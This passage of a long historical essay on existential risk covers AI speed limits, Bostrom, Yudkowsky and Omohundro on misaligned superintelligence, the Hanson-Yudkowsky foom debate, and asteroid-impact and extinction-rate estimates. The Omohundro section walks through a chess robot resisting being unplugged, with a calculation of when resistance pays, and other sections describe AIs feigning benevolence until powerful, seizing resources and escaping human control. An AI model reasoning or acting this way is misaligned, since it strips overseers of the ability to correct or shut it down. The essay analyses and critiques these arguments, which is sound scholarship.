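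The gain from simulation is less certain. The equations of quantum mechanics describe chemical reactions, but the computing time needed to solve them exactly grows exponentially with the number of particles. Chemists use approximations, and in a common one, doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation take roughly eight times as long. Programs trained on such calculations can run much faster, but they are reliable mainly for situations like those in their training data. The protein programs succeeded partly because biologists had spent decades measuring well over 100,000 protein structures. Nobody has a comparable collection of measurements for diamond mechanosynthesis.

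Thinking faster would not shorten the experiments themselves. Max More raised this objection in 1998, and a simple calculation shows its force. If a project needs *D* years of thinking and *L* years of laboratory work, and an AI thinks *s* times faster than people, the project takes

*T* = *L* + *D*/*s*.

Suppose, for illustration, that developing a nanofactory would take human researchers ten years of thinking plus ten years of physical experiments. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would still need slightly more than ten years if the experiments took just as long. Further gains in speed would save only a few days.

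A better mind would also need fewer experiments. If it could skip nine out of ten, the laboratory work in the example would fall to one year, and if it could skip 99 out of 100, to about five weeks. Yudkowsky and titotal disagree mostly about what fraction it could skip, which no experiment has measured. An AI could save more time by running many experiments at once, but only where one result does not depend on another. Doing so would also take more equipment and more helpers, any of whom might become suspicious.

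Developing the first replicator would therefore be the slow part of the physical step, since multiplication might then take days. If a defence relied on detecting the heat or dust of a growing population, it would start after most of the time people had to intervene was gone.

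## 2002 to 2008: from evolved replicators to AI with the wrong goals

An AI that could build replicators would still need a reason to do so. Leitl had looked for the reason in evolution, because things that copy themselves and compete for resources tend to end up promoting their own spread. Between 2001 and 2008, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro instead described a scenario in which people give a machine the wrong goal and it pursues that goal very competently, possibly using replicators as one means among others.

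In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to find its own values, but by 2001 he was treating its goals as something to design. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the features a benevolent machine would need and how its psychology would probably differ from a human one.

### Bostrom's badly programmed superintelligence

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed ways in which intelligent life from Earth might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people may be living. An accidental release of grey goo came sixth and an asteroid or comet impact tenth. Bostrom meant the order mainly as a basis for discussion.

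In Bostrom's example, somebody asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom attributed this to the programmers mistakenly making a subgoal into a supergoal. People want a problem solved for some other purpose, such as a safer bridge, and they stop when the solution costs more than the bridge is worth. A machine whose final goal is the solution has no such reason to stop. In 1998 Bostrom had found it hard to imagine why anyone would build a superintelligence devoted to park benches. The calculator example avoids that difficulty, because people ask computers to solve problems all the time.

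The scenario no longer needed software that evolves without limit, which Ray's experiments had failed to produce. Any method of building a sufficiently capable machine would do. But the new version made the demanding assumption that the machine, like Bostrom's calculator, would keep one goal and pursue it past every obstacle. A replicator needs no goal to consume the biosphere. Leitl wanted to quarantine dangerous code, but quarantine does not correct a mistaken goal, so the designers would now have to get the goal right before the machine became powerful.

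Evolution remained part of the argument, but with a smaller role. Bostrom had a separate category, "whimpers", for civilisations that evolve gradually until the things people value have disappeared. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues treated evolution as another source of bad goals. They argued that selection would favour AIs that spent resources on reproducing instead of supporting humans, and that these AIs might pretend to be benevolent until they were powerful.

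Bostrom also listed AI and nanotechnology separately, although the older scenario had combined them. In the entry he ranked first, a malicious person releases the replicators. An AI that used replicators for its own ends would belong under the fourth entry, so someone adding up the probabilities on such a list could mistakenly count it twice.

### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a capable machine can do harm even if its goal is harmless. By "drives" he meant tendencies that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. He presented the argument in a ten-minute talk at a conference in Memphis that March. An earlier speaker, on military robots, had suggested that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines, and Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could do harm. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009),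 sets out the reasoning step by step.

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions in the world most likely to achieve it, whether its makers used neural networks, genetic algorithms or anything else. Ordinary chess programs do not fit this definition. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the space it searches. No sequence of chess moves unplugs a computer or robs a bank. The objection is right about such programs but does not apply to Omohundro's robot, whose model of the world includes roboticists and power cables as well as chess pieces.

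The second premise is that the robot can change itself. Improving its search method would be very valuable because it would help in every later game. Omohundro thought that barriers would not prevent such changes, because a capable system would treat them as problems to solve. If its designers made it unwilling to rewrite its own code, it might build another program to do the work. How far this holds depends on how strong the barriers are relative to the machine's abilities.

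The third premise concerns rationality. Suppose that someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay a dollar for each move to a preferred city. After three moves they are back where they began, three dollars poorer. A result in economics, the expected utility theorem, states that an agent can avoid exploitable losses only if it behaves as though it chose the action *a* with the highest value of

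EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*).

Here P is the probability the agent gives to each outcome *o* if it takes the action, and U measures how desirable that outcome is. Omohundro argued that natural selection removes only the weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time, while a self-improving machine could search its own design for every possible weakness and remove those that took few resources to fix.

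The theorem supports the argument less than it may appear to, because it doesn't restrict which outcomes U can value highly. A machine whose U gave a high value to obeying a shutdown order could also satisfy the theorem. The dangerous behaviour comes from a U that counts only chess victories.

Fourth, the system will protect its goal. A book-loving machine that acquired the goal of burning books would then work against what it values now, so it has reason to prevent the change. Yudkowsky and colleagues give the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. Omohundro allowed for odd exceptions, such as a machine that adds a wasteful desire for revenge to its own goals and shows it to an enemy as a deterrent.

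Self-protection is the fifth step, because a robot can't win games after it is switched off. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if left running, but there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will unplug it. If it does nothing, it can expect 900 wins. If it can certainly prevent the unplugging by giving up 20 games, it can expect 980. But if the attempt has a 30 percent chance of failing and causing immediate shutdown, it can expect only 0.7 × 980 = 686, so it does better not to resist. With these numbers, resisting is better only if the chance of failure is below about 8 percent. The same goal can therefore make a machine obedient while it is weak and dangerous once it is strong, so its good behaviour while weak is little evidence of how it would behave later.

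Finally, space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes the robot breaking into computers for processing power and robbing banks to pay for chess books and tutors. It also has a reason to copy itself, because losing one copy then matters less. Copying was essential to the evolved replicator, but the robot does it only to serve its goal. Nanotechnology is also a means to an end in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, where Omohundro (2007) expected the search for efficiency to lead to atomically precise structures, because they get the most out of each atom.

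This last premise is strongest for goals without an upper limit, such as winning as many games as possible. A machine whose goal was to win one game would gain much less from robbing a bank, though extra certainty of winning might still be of some use to it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives a clearer exception, a machine whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. *AI prediction case study 5* classes Omohundro's support for his claims as philosophical argument and expert judgement, which is fair, since he reported no experiment. His reasoning shows that certain goals in certain machines naturally lead to these tendencies, but not how often people would build such machines.

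### Why indifference is enough

An indifferent machine harms people only if it comes into conflict with them, and Omohundro's premises about resources and self-protection explain why a capable machine probably would. The robot's U includes no penalty for murder, so the robot would choose between killing the roboticist and sparing him only by how many games it expects to win.

Yudkowsky's well-known version of this is that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". It comes from Yudkowsky (2006), a chapter on AI as a global risk drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited and published in 2008.

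Much of the chapter explains why people find such a mind hard to imagine. Human minds have roughly the same machinery, including the same basic emotions, because a complex adaptation can spread only if nearly everyone already has the genes it requires. If an adaptation requires ten genes and each is present in half the population, only one person in 1,024 has all ten. People predict others by imagining themselves in their place, and do the same with machines without noticing. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told subjects stories about a computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When the subjects retold the stories, they tended to treat Uncomp as if it had human limits, such as being in one place at a time.

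This is a good reason not to assume that a machine will be either kind or ambitious. Yudkowsky needs Omohundro's argument, or something like it, to conclude that an unfamiliar mind would be dangerous.

He also thought people underestimated what intelligence could do, because the word made them think of a clever professor instead of the difference between humans and mice. Even guns, which someone might cite as more powerful than intelligence, exist because humans invented them. This shows how much power intelligence can eventually produce, but it is weaker evidence about a single machine, since guns took many generations of people to develop, and each generation had the previous one's tools.

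### Moral insight, chosen goals and rival machines

Yudkowsky had once relied on the possibility that a superintelligence would discover that killing people is wrong. He later argued that a machine might understand exactly why people condemn murder without having any reason to agree with them. He illustrated this with old pulp magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. If a critic pointed out that the insect would surely prefer other insects, the illustrator might reply that advanced aliens would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer themselves to like it. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change.

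Some philosophers believe that no rational agent can recognise a moral truth without being moved to act on it. They may be right, but a designer who relied on this disputed theory would be risking everyone's lives.

A more practical objection is that designers choose the goals, want machines that people can live with, and will correct faults they notice. Yudkowsky's main worry was about faults they would not notice. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed teaching machines to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and movements, and then making human happiness their basic motive. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence built this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. The training examples would have included no such pictures, so the designers would have had no warning. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that people cannot list all their values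 by looking inward, and that a machine with the moral code of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

Designers may also choose a harmful goal on purpose. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, suggested in 2006 that human-level AI would most likely appear first in software for managing corporations, because companies had the money to develop it and would profit from better decisions. He expected them to program it to compete first and to consider ethics or the environment later, if at all. The owners really would want the profits, so nobody would have confused a subgoal with a supergoal. Hall's scenario is more believable than a request that destroys the solar system, because it needs no strange mistake and gives the machine money and staff from the start. It also gives people more chances to intervene, since companies face auditors, competitors and courts.

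Other machines might also restrain a dangerous one. Omohundro compared his chess robot to a human sociopath and noted that laws and law enforcement usually keep sociopaths from causing harm. He wanted designers to give machines cooperative goals, and society to create a similar legal system for them. In later talks, whose abstracts Self-Aware Systems published, he argued that machines of unequal power could coexist because some problems, such as breaking encryption, are much easier to set than to solve. He thought physical equivalents of encryption could help a weaker system defend itself.

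Such a balance would not protect people if all the machines were indifferent to them, and it also requires several machines of comparable strength.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on a single winner

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online, mainly about whether there would be several AIs or just one. They published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

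Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve the tools again, and keep the results secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a clear lead in a very general technology and planned to use its tools to build better ones, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

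Hanson then listed factors that affect whether one competitor gets far ahead of the others. A large gap is more likely if success depends on a few crucial choices, and less likely if competitors can copy one another or need one another's products. He thought farming and industry had spread widely mainly because information about them leaked. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

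That speed matters because of compound growth. If two projects grow at the same exponential rate and one is ahead by a time *L*, their abilities differ by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time. A six-month lead gives a factor of about 1.4 if the doubling time is one year, and 2^26, or about 67 million, if it is one week. Leaks reduce *L*, so a fast project would dominate only if it kept its methods secret.

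Yudkowsky's chapter explains why the doubling might become fast by comparing self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to *k* others and *k* is 0.9994, one improvement eventually produces 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667, and the process stops. If *k* is 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. After years of modest progress, a tiny gain in ability could therefore set off an explosion. The comparison assumes that *k* stays constant, but *k* would fall if the easiest improvements came first, as Hanson had argued in 1998. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged this, and answered that by the time someone wrote the right software, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it.

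Yudkowsky's best historical evidence was the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees share a fairly recent ancestor, and human brains are only three or four times as large, yet humans have taken over the planet. His other case was the origin of life. Hanson agreed that today's form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any rival. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his tools did little to improve the minds that used them, while an AI would be improving its own mind.

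Both men's examples fit Hanson's rule about leaks. Chimpanzees could not copy human brains, but farmers could copy their neighbours. AI resembles both cases, because a project can keep its program secret, but anyone who steals the program has all of it. The human case is good evidence that a small difference in design can have enormous effects. It is weaker evidence that a single project would benefit from such a difference, because it involved a whole species and took hundreds of thousands of years.

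The debate also returned to nanotechnology. Yudkowsky pointed out that Engelbart had needed other companies for his chips and electricity. He argued that a group with mature molecular manufacturing could make its own solar cells and find spare parts everywhere, since atoms of the same kind are identical, and so could keep growing without trading with the rest of the world. Hanson replied that futurists tended to imagine self-sufficiency, in space colonies and lone AIs as well as nanotechnology, although economies had grown by becoming more interdependent.

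He also denied that production tends to become more local. The output of a plant that processes bulk materials grows with its volume, but its cost grows roughly with its surface area, or the two-thirds power of volume. A plant with eight times the volume therefore costs about four times as much, which halves the cost of each unit. Home computers had spread despite these economies of scale because sharing a large machine was a nuisance, but their spread did not establish a general rule.

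Hanson's point about what ordinary buyers would choose is strong, but an AI trying to escape human control might accept much higher costs to become independent. It would still have to trade until its factories could supply themselves, so the disagreement is partly about how long it would need human suppliers.

### Later criticism of the growth and power-seeking arguments

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised both halves of the case. His argument against rapid self-improvement is that good ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks hold back the whole process, and exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance. One of his examples is that keeping the density of transistors on chips doubling on schedule took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

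The chip figures can also support Yudkowsky. If density doubled every two years or so, there were about 21 doublings over this period. Each needed roughly 15 percent more researchers than the one before, and the number of human researchers could not grow much faster than that. But if AI did the research, and each doubling of density allowed twice as many AI researchers to run, the number of researchers would grow much faster than the number needed. Rising difficulty alone does not rule out an explosion. Bottlenecks, such as the slow experiments Max More had pointed to, are a stronger objection.

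Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the appeal to "instrumental convergence", the later name for Omohundro's idea that the same means, such as power, serve many different goals. Power can be useful to an agent that does not pursue it, and an agent can pursue some power without taking enough to disempower humanity, so an argument for catastrophe has to address both possibilities.

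Mathematical versions of Omohundro's idea are meant to show that most goals favour keeping options open. Suppose that switching a machine off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on allows three others. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, the top-ranked one requires staying on in three cases out of four. If staying on allows 99 outcomes instead of three, the figure is 99 in 100. The assumption of equal likelihood is weak because designers do not pick a ranking at random. They may train a machine to accept being switched off, and experiments are needed to find out how often that training works.

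## 1980 to 2026: how the risk of an asteroid impact came to be measured

Asteroids, unlike machines with harmful goals, have left craters that people can count. Before 1980, however, few scientists thought of impacts as a danger to the human species. That year the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel described a thin layer of clay from the end of the Cretaceous period, when the dinosaurs died out. The clay contained about 30 times as much iridium as the surrounding rock in Italy, and about 160 times as much in Denmark. Iridium is very rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. They estimated the total amount of iridium in the layer worldwide, divided it by the concentration in meteorites, and calculated that an asteroid roughly 10 km wide had hit the Earth.

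Geologists later identified the crater, Chicxulub in Mexico, which is about 200 km across. According to *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993), the impact released more than 100 million megatons of energy (one megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). The impact probably darkened the whole planet for many months. NASA held a workshop on the danger in 1981 and never published the proceedings, but the workshop's estimates of how often impacts occur were close to those researchers used in 1993.

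### From craters to a rate

Rocks from the Apollo missions showed that the Moon's dark lava plains are more than 3 billion years old, and they have collected craters ever since they formed. Dividing the number of craters by the area and age of the plains gives an impact rate. For example, if asteroids above a certain size had made five craters per million square kilometres in 3 billion years, the whole Moon, with an area of 38 million square kilometres, would have received about 190 such impacts, or one every 16 million years. The Earth has 13.5 times the area, so it would receive one about every 1.2 million years, and slightly more often because its stronger gravity pulls in more objects that would otherwise miss.

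Astronomers also estimate the risk from telescope observations, by multiplying the number of asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit by each one's average chance of hitting the Earth in a given year. Chapman (2004), in *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*, put the number wider than 1 km at about 1,100. If one of them hits every 500,000 years, each has an average chance of about 1 in 550 million per year.

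Craters record real impacts, but they give an average over billions of years. *Dealing with the impact hazard* (Morrison 2002) acknowledges that scientists know little about how the rate has varied. Comets are one possible source of variation. *Narrative Report on the Hazard to Civilization due to Fireballs and Comets*, by the astronomer Clube, warned about giant comets such as Chiron, which orbits beyond Saturn and might one day move into the inner solar system. Telescopes count current objects but miss faint ones. Morrison and his co-authors found that the crater and telescope methods agreed well for asteroids wider than 100 metres, which is a good reason to trust the result.

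### From a rate to a lifetime risk

Morrison and colleagues estimated how many people each size of impact would kill. A blast like the one that flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908 happens every few centuries and would kill about 14,000 people on average, though most such blasts would hit uninhabited places. Larger impacts would kill more people, and a much larger one would throw up enough fine dust to cool the whole planet and ruin harvests. They defined a global catastrophe as one that kills more than a quarter of the world's population, and set the threshold for causing one at 500,000 megatons. A stony asteroid about 1.6 km wide would release that much energy, and an impact at least that large hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years.

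The yearly risk to one person is the chance of such an impact multiplied by the chance that it kills that person:

1/500,000 × 1/4 = 1/2,000,000.

Over a 70-year life, this comes to about 1 in 29,000. Morrison and colleagues, who also included tsunamis from ocean impacts, put the lifetime risk at about 1 in 20,000. Because the threshold was uncertain, they gave a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000.

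Chapman and Morrison made the case to a wider scientific audience in *Nature* in 1994. The newspapers liked the comparisons. In *Beware bolts from the blue*, Ball told readers of the *Independent* that they were as likely to die in an impact as in an aeroplane crash. This is correct as an average, but aeroplane crashes kill people nearly every year, whereas most of the asteroid figure comes from an event that might kill 1.5 billion people and has never happened in recorded history.

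Most of the lifetime figure comes from impacts just above the threshold, which three-quarters of humanity would survive, so it is also not a probability of extinction. An impact like Chicxulub might kill all 5 billion people then alive, but if it happens once in 100 million years, that averages 50 deaths a year, compared with about 3,000 for impacts near the threshold. Morrison and colleagues thought a large comet might cause human extinction, and put the yearly probability below 1 in 100 million.

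### How finding asteroids lowers the risk

By the end of 1992 astronomers had catalogued 163 asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, and had found fewer than 10 percent of those 1 km wide. Chapman reported that by 2004 they had found well over half of those wider than 1 km. In 2025 NASA's catalogue contained roughly 870 asteroids of that size, more than 90 percent of the estimated total. It also contained more than 11,000 asteroids wider than 140 metres, less than half of the estimated 25,000. An asteroid 140 metres wide could devastate a region without endangering the human species.

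Finding an asteroid changes the estimated risk without changing the asteroid's orbit, because once astronomers have calculated the orbit, they can usually tell whether the asteroid could hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Suppose that asteroids wider than 1 km hit once in 500,000 years on average, so the probability for an average century is 1 in 5,000. If astronomers have found 95 percent of them and none of those will hit this century, the remaining risk comes from the other 5 percent. The probability then falls to about 1 in 100,000, provided that the undiscovered asteroids are no more dangerous than the others. If one of the known asteroids had been on course to hit, the probability would have risen to nearly 1.

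Surveys help much less with comets from the outer solar system, because these can appear with perhaps a year's warning. Morrison and colleagues thought such comets probably hit less than a quarter as often as asteroids of the same energy. If the fraction were close to a quarter, comets would add a risk of about 1 in 20,000 per century, five times as much as the undiscovered asteroids in this example. So a nearly complete asteroid survey can't reduce the total risk to nearly zero.

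A survey also gives people time to change an asteroid's path. On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of nearly 12 hours by about 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. Debris thrown off the surface added to the push.

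DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by only about 3 millimetres per second. A change of 1 centimetre per second would move an asteroid about 3,000 km in ten years, or up to about three times as far if the push also changes the length of its orbit. The Earth's radius is 6,400 km, so deflection can work if it starts years before the predicted impact. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) calls an impact a disaster that people can prevent, given vigilance and enough warning. DART is good evidence for this for small asteroids. An asteroid 1 km wide would have about 240 times the mass of Dimorphos, and nobody has tried to move one that large.

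### 2024 YR4

The estimated probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth can change while the asteroid stays on the same course, as happened with 2024 YR4. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. Monitoring centres soon found that it might hit on 22 December 2032. On 27 January 2025 the probability passed 1 percent, and the asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which ranks impact threats from 0 to 10. No asteroid had been above level 2 since Apophis in 2004.

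Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, estimated that asteroids of that object's size hit the Earth about every 5,000 years, and called a 1 percent impact probability a 1-in-50-year event. If one in a hundred warnings at that probability ends in an impact, the warnings should come about every 50 years. Researchers can therefore also use the impact rate to check how unusual a warning is.

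The probability of impact kept rising in February. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives 2.3 percent early in the month and 3.1 percent on 18 February, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of this size or larger. The estimate fell to 1.5 percent the next day, to 0.28 percent after another night of observations, and to 0.004 percent within days.

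The probability rose and then fell because the range of positions the asteroid could occupy in 2032 was shrinking. Astronomers calculate this range, and the probability of impact is the share of it that the Earth covers, with more weight given to the likelier positions. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) explained that the Earth fills more of the range as it shrinks. Once the Earth is outside the range, the probability drops quickly.

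A simplified calculation shows the effect. Treat the possible positions as points along a line, with a best estimate at distance *d* from the Earth and a standard error σ. If the Earth has width *w*, and *w* is small compared with σ,

P ≈ *w* / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−*d*²/2σ²).

Let *w* be 13,000 km and *d* be 280,000 km, roughly the distance in the latest calculations. The best estimate stays fixed, and only the uncertainty changes.

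| Standard error | Probability of impact |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | 0.5 percent |
| 280,000 km | 1.1 percent |
| 100,000 km | 0.1 percent |
| 50,000 km | About 1 in 60 million |

The real probability rose above 1.1 percent because new observations also shifted the best estimate, which for a while was closer to the Earth.

The timing of the fall in impact probability depended partly on the Moon. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, report that bright moonlight prevented new observations for about a week in mid-February. By the time the sky was dark again, the asteroid was so faint that only larger telescopes could provide useful measurements. Those telescopes' observations in the second half of the month ruled out the impact. The impact probability for Apophis similarly reached almost 3 percent in 2004, then fell sharply after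 astronomers found images of it taken three months before its discovery.

If the calculation behind a 3 percent warning is sound, astronomers should not discount it just because the figure will probably collapse. The impact probability will fall to zero for about 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3 percent and rise to 100 percent for the other three, so the average is still 3 percent. CBS News quoted ESA's Richard Moissl making a similar point in February, that the probability could go up although nothing had truly changed.

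The Moon remained within the range after the Earth had left it, so the chance of a lunar impact rose. By mid-2025 the best estimate was about 9,800 km from the middle of a 2,630 km wide band that led to the Moon, with a standard error of 23,000 km. With these numbers, the formula gives 4.2 percent, close to NASA's published 4.3 percent.

The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was too faint for ground-based telescopes. de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, used the images to reduce the standard error to 720 km, which put the nearest path to a lunar impact 28 standard errors away. They expect the asteroid to pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, and they found no possible impact with the Earth in the next 100 years. NASA (2026) stressed that the asteroid's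 path had not shifted and only the precision had improved. In September, Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, gave its width as about 61 metres, which is too small to have threatened more than a region.

### Whether people would die out

Scientists know how often large impacts happen to within a factor of a few. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists one impact every 500,000 years for asteroids wider than 1 km. Morrison and colleagues had given the same interval for asteroids wider than about 1.6 km. Smaller asteroids are more common, so the two estimates differ by perhaps a factor of two or three.

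| Impact | Average interval | Probability in an average century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 | 5,000 years | 2 percent |
| Asteroid wider than 1 km | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid wider than 5 km | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Impact that severely disrupts photosynthesis | 15 million years | 1 in 150,000 |
| Impact on the scale of Chicxulub | 100 million years | 1 in a million |

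The effects on people are much less certain. The main danger is an impact winter, in which dust high in the atmosphere blocks sunlight. In the calculations that Morrison and colleagues used, an impact of 100,000 megatons would affect the climate about as much as a large volcanic eruption. One of a million megatons would block more than 99 percent of sunlight, enough to freeze much of the world and destroy crops on a large scale. The researchers called the range between the two a grey area. Morrison and colleagues put their threshold near the top of it, but thought the true value could be ten times lower or higher.

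Part of that uncertainty is physical, since nobody has measured how much fine dust a large impact produces. The rest concerns society. Few countries store enough food for a year, and hungry countries might stop trading or go to war. People might also mistake an impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Researchers cannot use a physical model of dust to estimate how many deaths would follow from any of this.

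Extinction would require much more than a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. This counts strongly against extinction from an impact near the threshold, but less strongly against extinction from one like Chicxulub. Most large land animals died out then, but they had no stored food, fuel or warning. A few thousand people with supplies might outlast the darkness, though they would then have to grow food in a badly damaged world without the industries they had relied on.

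The probability of extinction is the probability of an impact multiplied by *q*, the probability that the impact kills everyone. For asteroids wider than 5 km, the same impact rate gives a 1 in 6 million chance of extinction per century if *q* is 1 percent, and 1 in 120,000 if *q* is 50 percent. The choice of *q* is a judgement, but because *q* cannot exceed 1, the probability of extinction cannot exceed the probability of an impact.

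### What survival can show about extinction rates

Humans' survival of every impact so far is weaker evidence than it seems that *q* is small or that deadly events are rare, because nobody could have observed the extinction of their own species. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom point out that even if something sterilised the average planet every 10,000 years, any observers would find themselves on a planet that had escaped. The Earth's long history of life therefore cannot by itself rule out such a high rate.

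They solved this by using the Earth's age. Habitable planets began forming well before the Earth did, and if catastrophes were frequent, few late-forming planets would survive long enough to have observers. Suppose that equal numbers of planets form 5 billion and 9 billion years after the Big Bang, and that catastrophes strike each region of space once per billion years on average. A region is then e⁴, or about 55, times less likely to survive until observers appear on the later planets than until they appear on the earlier ones. Only about 2 percent of observers would live on the later planets.

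Tegmark and Bostrom did the same calculation with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that the average interval between sterilising catastrophes is at least 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9 percent confidence that it is at least 1.1 billion. They didn't need to know how long observers take to evolve, because that delay reduces the survivors from early and late planets by the same factor. The method assumes that people are typical observers, which seems reasonable but is hard to test.

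The bound covers only events that permanently sterilise a planet, so it is of very little use for estimating the risk of an asteroid that kills everyone but leaves bacteria and insects alive. It was most useful for a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and arrive without warning. Astronomers did not need it for asteroid impacts, because they can measure the frequency of impacts without this bias. Tegmark and Bostrom also listed annihilation by a hostile race of space-colonising robots among the catastrophes their argument could cover, but they excluded disasters that depend on human technology, including nanotechnology.

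Snyder-Beattie and colleagues studied human extinction specifically. They assumed that all natural causes together, including unidentified ones, produce extinction at a constant yearly rate μ. The chance of surviving for *t* years is then exp(−μ*t*), and a rate that makes humanity's survival extremely unlikely explains the evidence poorly. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million if μ were 1 in 14,000 per year, and one in ten if it were 1 in 87,000. They regarded the first rate as almost impossible and the second as unlikely. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the 1 in 87,000 bound to 1 in 870,000.

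These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower. A rate of 1 in 870,000 per year amounts to about 1 in 8,700 over a century, a much higher bound than the crater record gives for asteroids wider than 5 km. The method's advantage is that it covers every natural danger, not only impacts.

Only a species that had survived could do this calculation, so the result could be biased in the way Tegmark and Bostrom described. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by supposing that early humans had to reach some further stage, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. If this happens by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the bias changes the strictest bound by a factor of about 1.2 at most, and the others by less than 2. The correction is small because, if extinction were very likely, the few species that reached that stage would mostly have done so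 quickly and would have a short history, unlike humans.

The argument fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop. Every species able to ask about its extinction rate would then have survived that long, however high the rate, so its survival would not be evidence about the rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought such a rigid schedule implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If the timing could differ by more than 100,000 years between groups of the same species, it was probably not fixed for the species as a whole.

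They also compared their bounds with evidence that is less affected by this bias. Fossils suggest that mammal species typically die out at a rate of no more than about 1.8 per million species per year, well below the bound of 1 in 87,000. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record shows only 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years, even counting the smaller ones. None of these gives the human extinction rate directly, but a much higher natural rate for humans would need a special explanation.

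The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Humanity's survival over 200,000 years is evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but not about the risk from nuclear weapons or machines that might become more capable than their makers, because these were absent for nearly all of that time.

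## 1996 to 2010: the first probability estimates and the problem of faulty calculations

Humanity's long survival can't be used to estimate the danger from new machines, so the first people who tried to estimate it had to rely mostly on judgement. Three well-known early estimates, from 1996, 2002 and 2003, covered all dangers together, with no separate figure for AI.

### Leslie, Bostrom and Rees

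The philosopher John Leslie wrote in *The End of the World* (1996) that humanity had perhaps a 70 percent chance of surviving the next five centuries. He considered a long list of dangers, including nanotechnology and computers, and took account of the "doomsday argument", which treats each person as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live.

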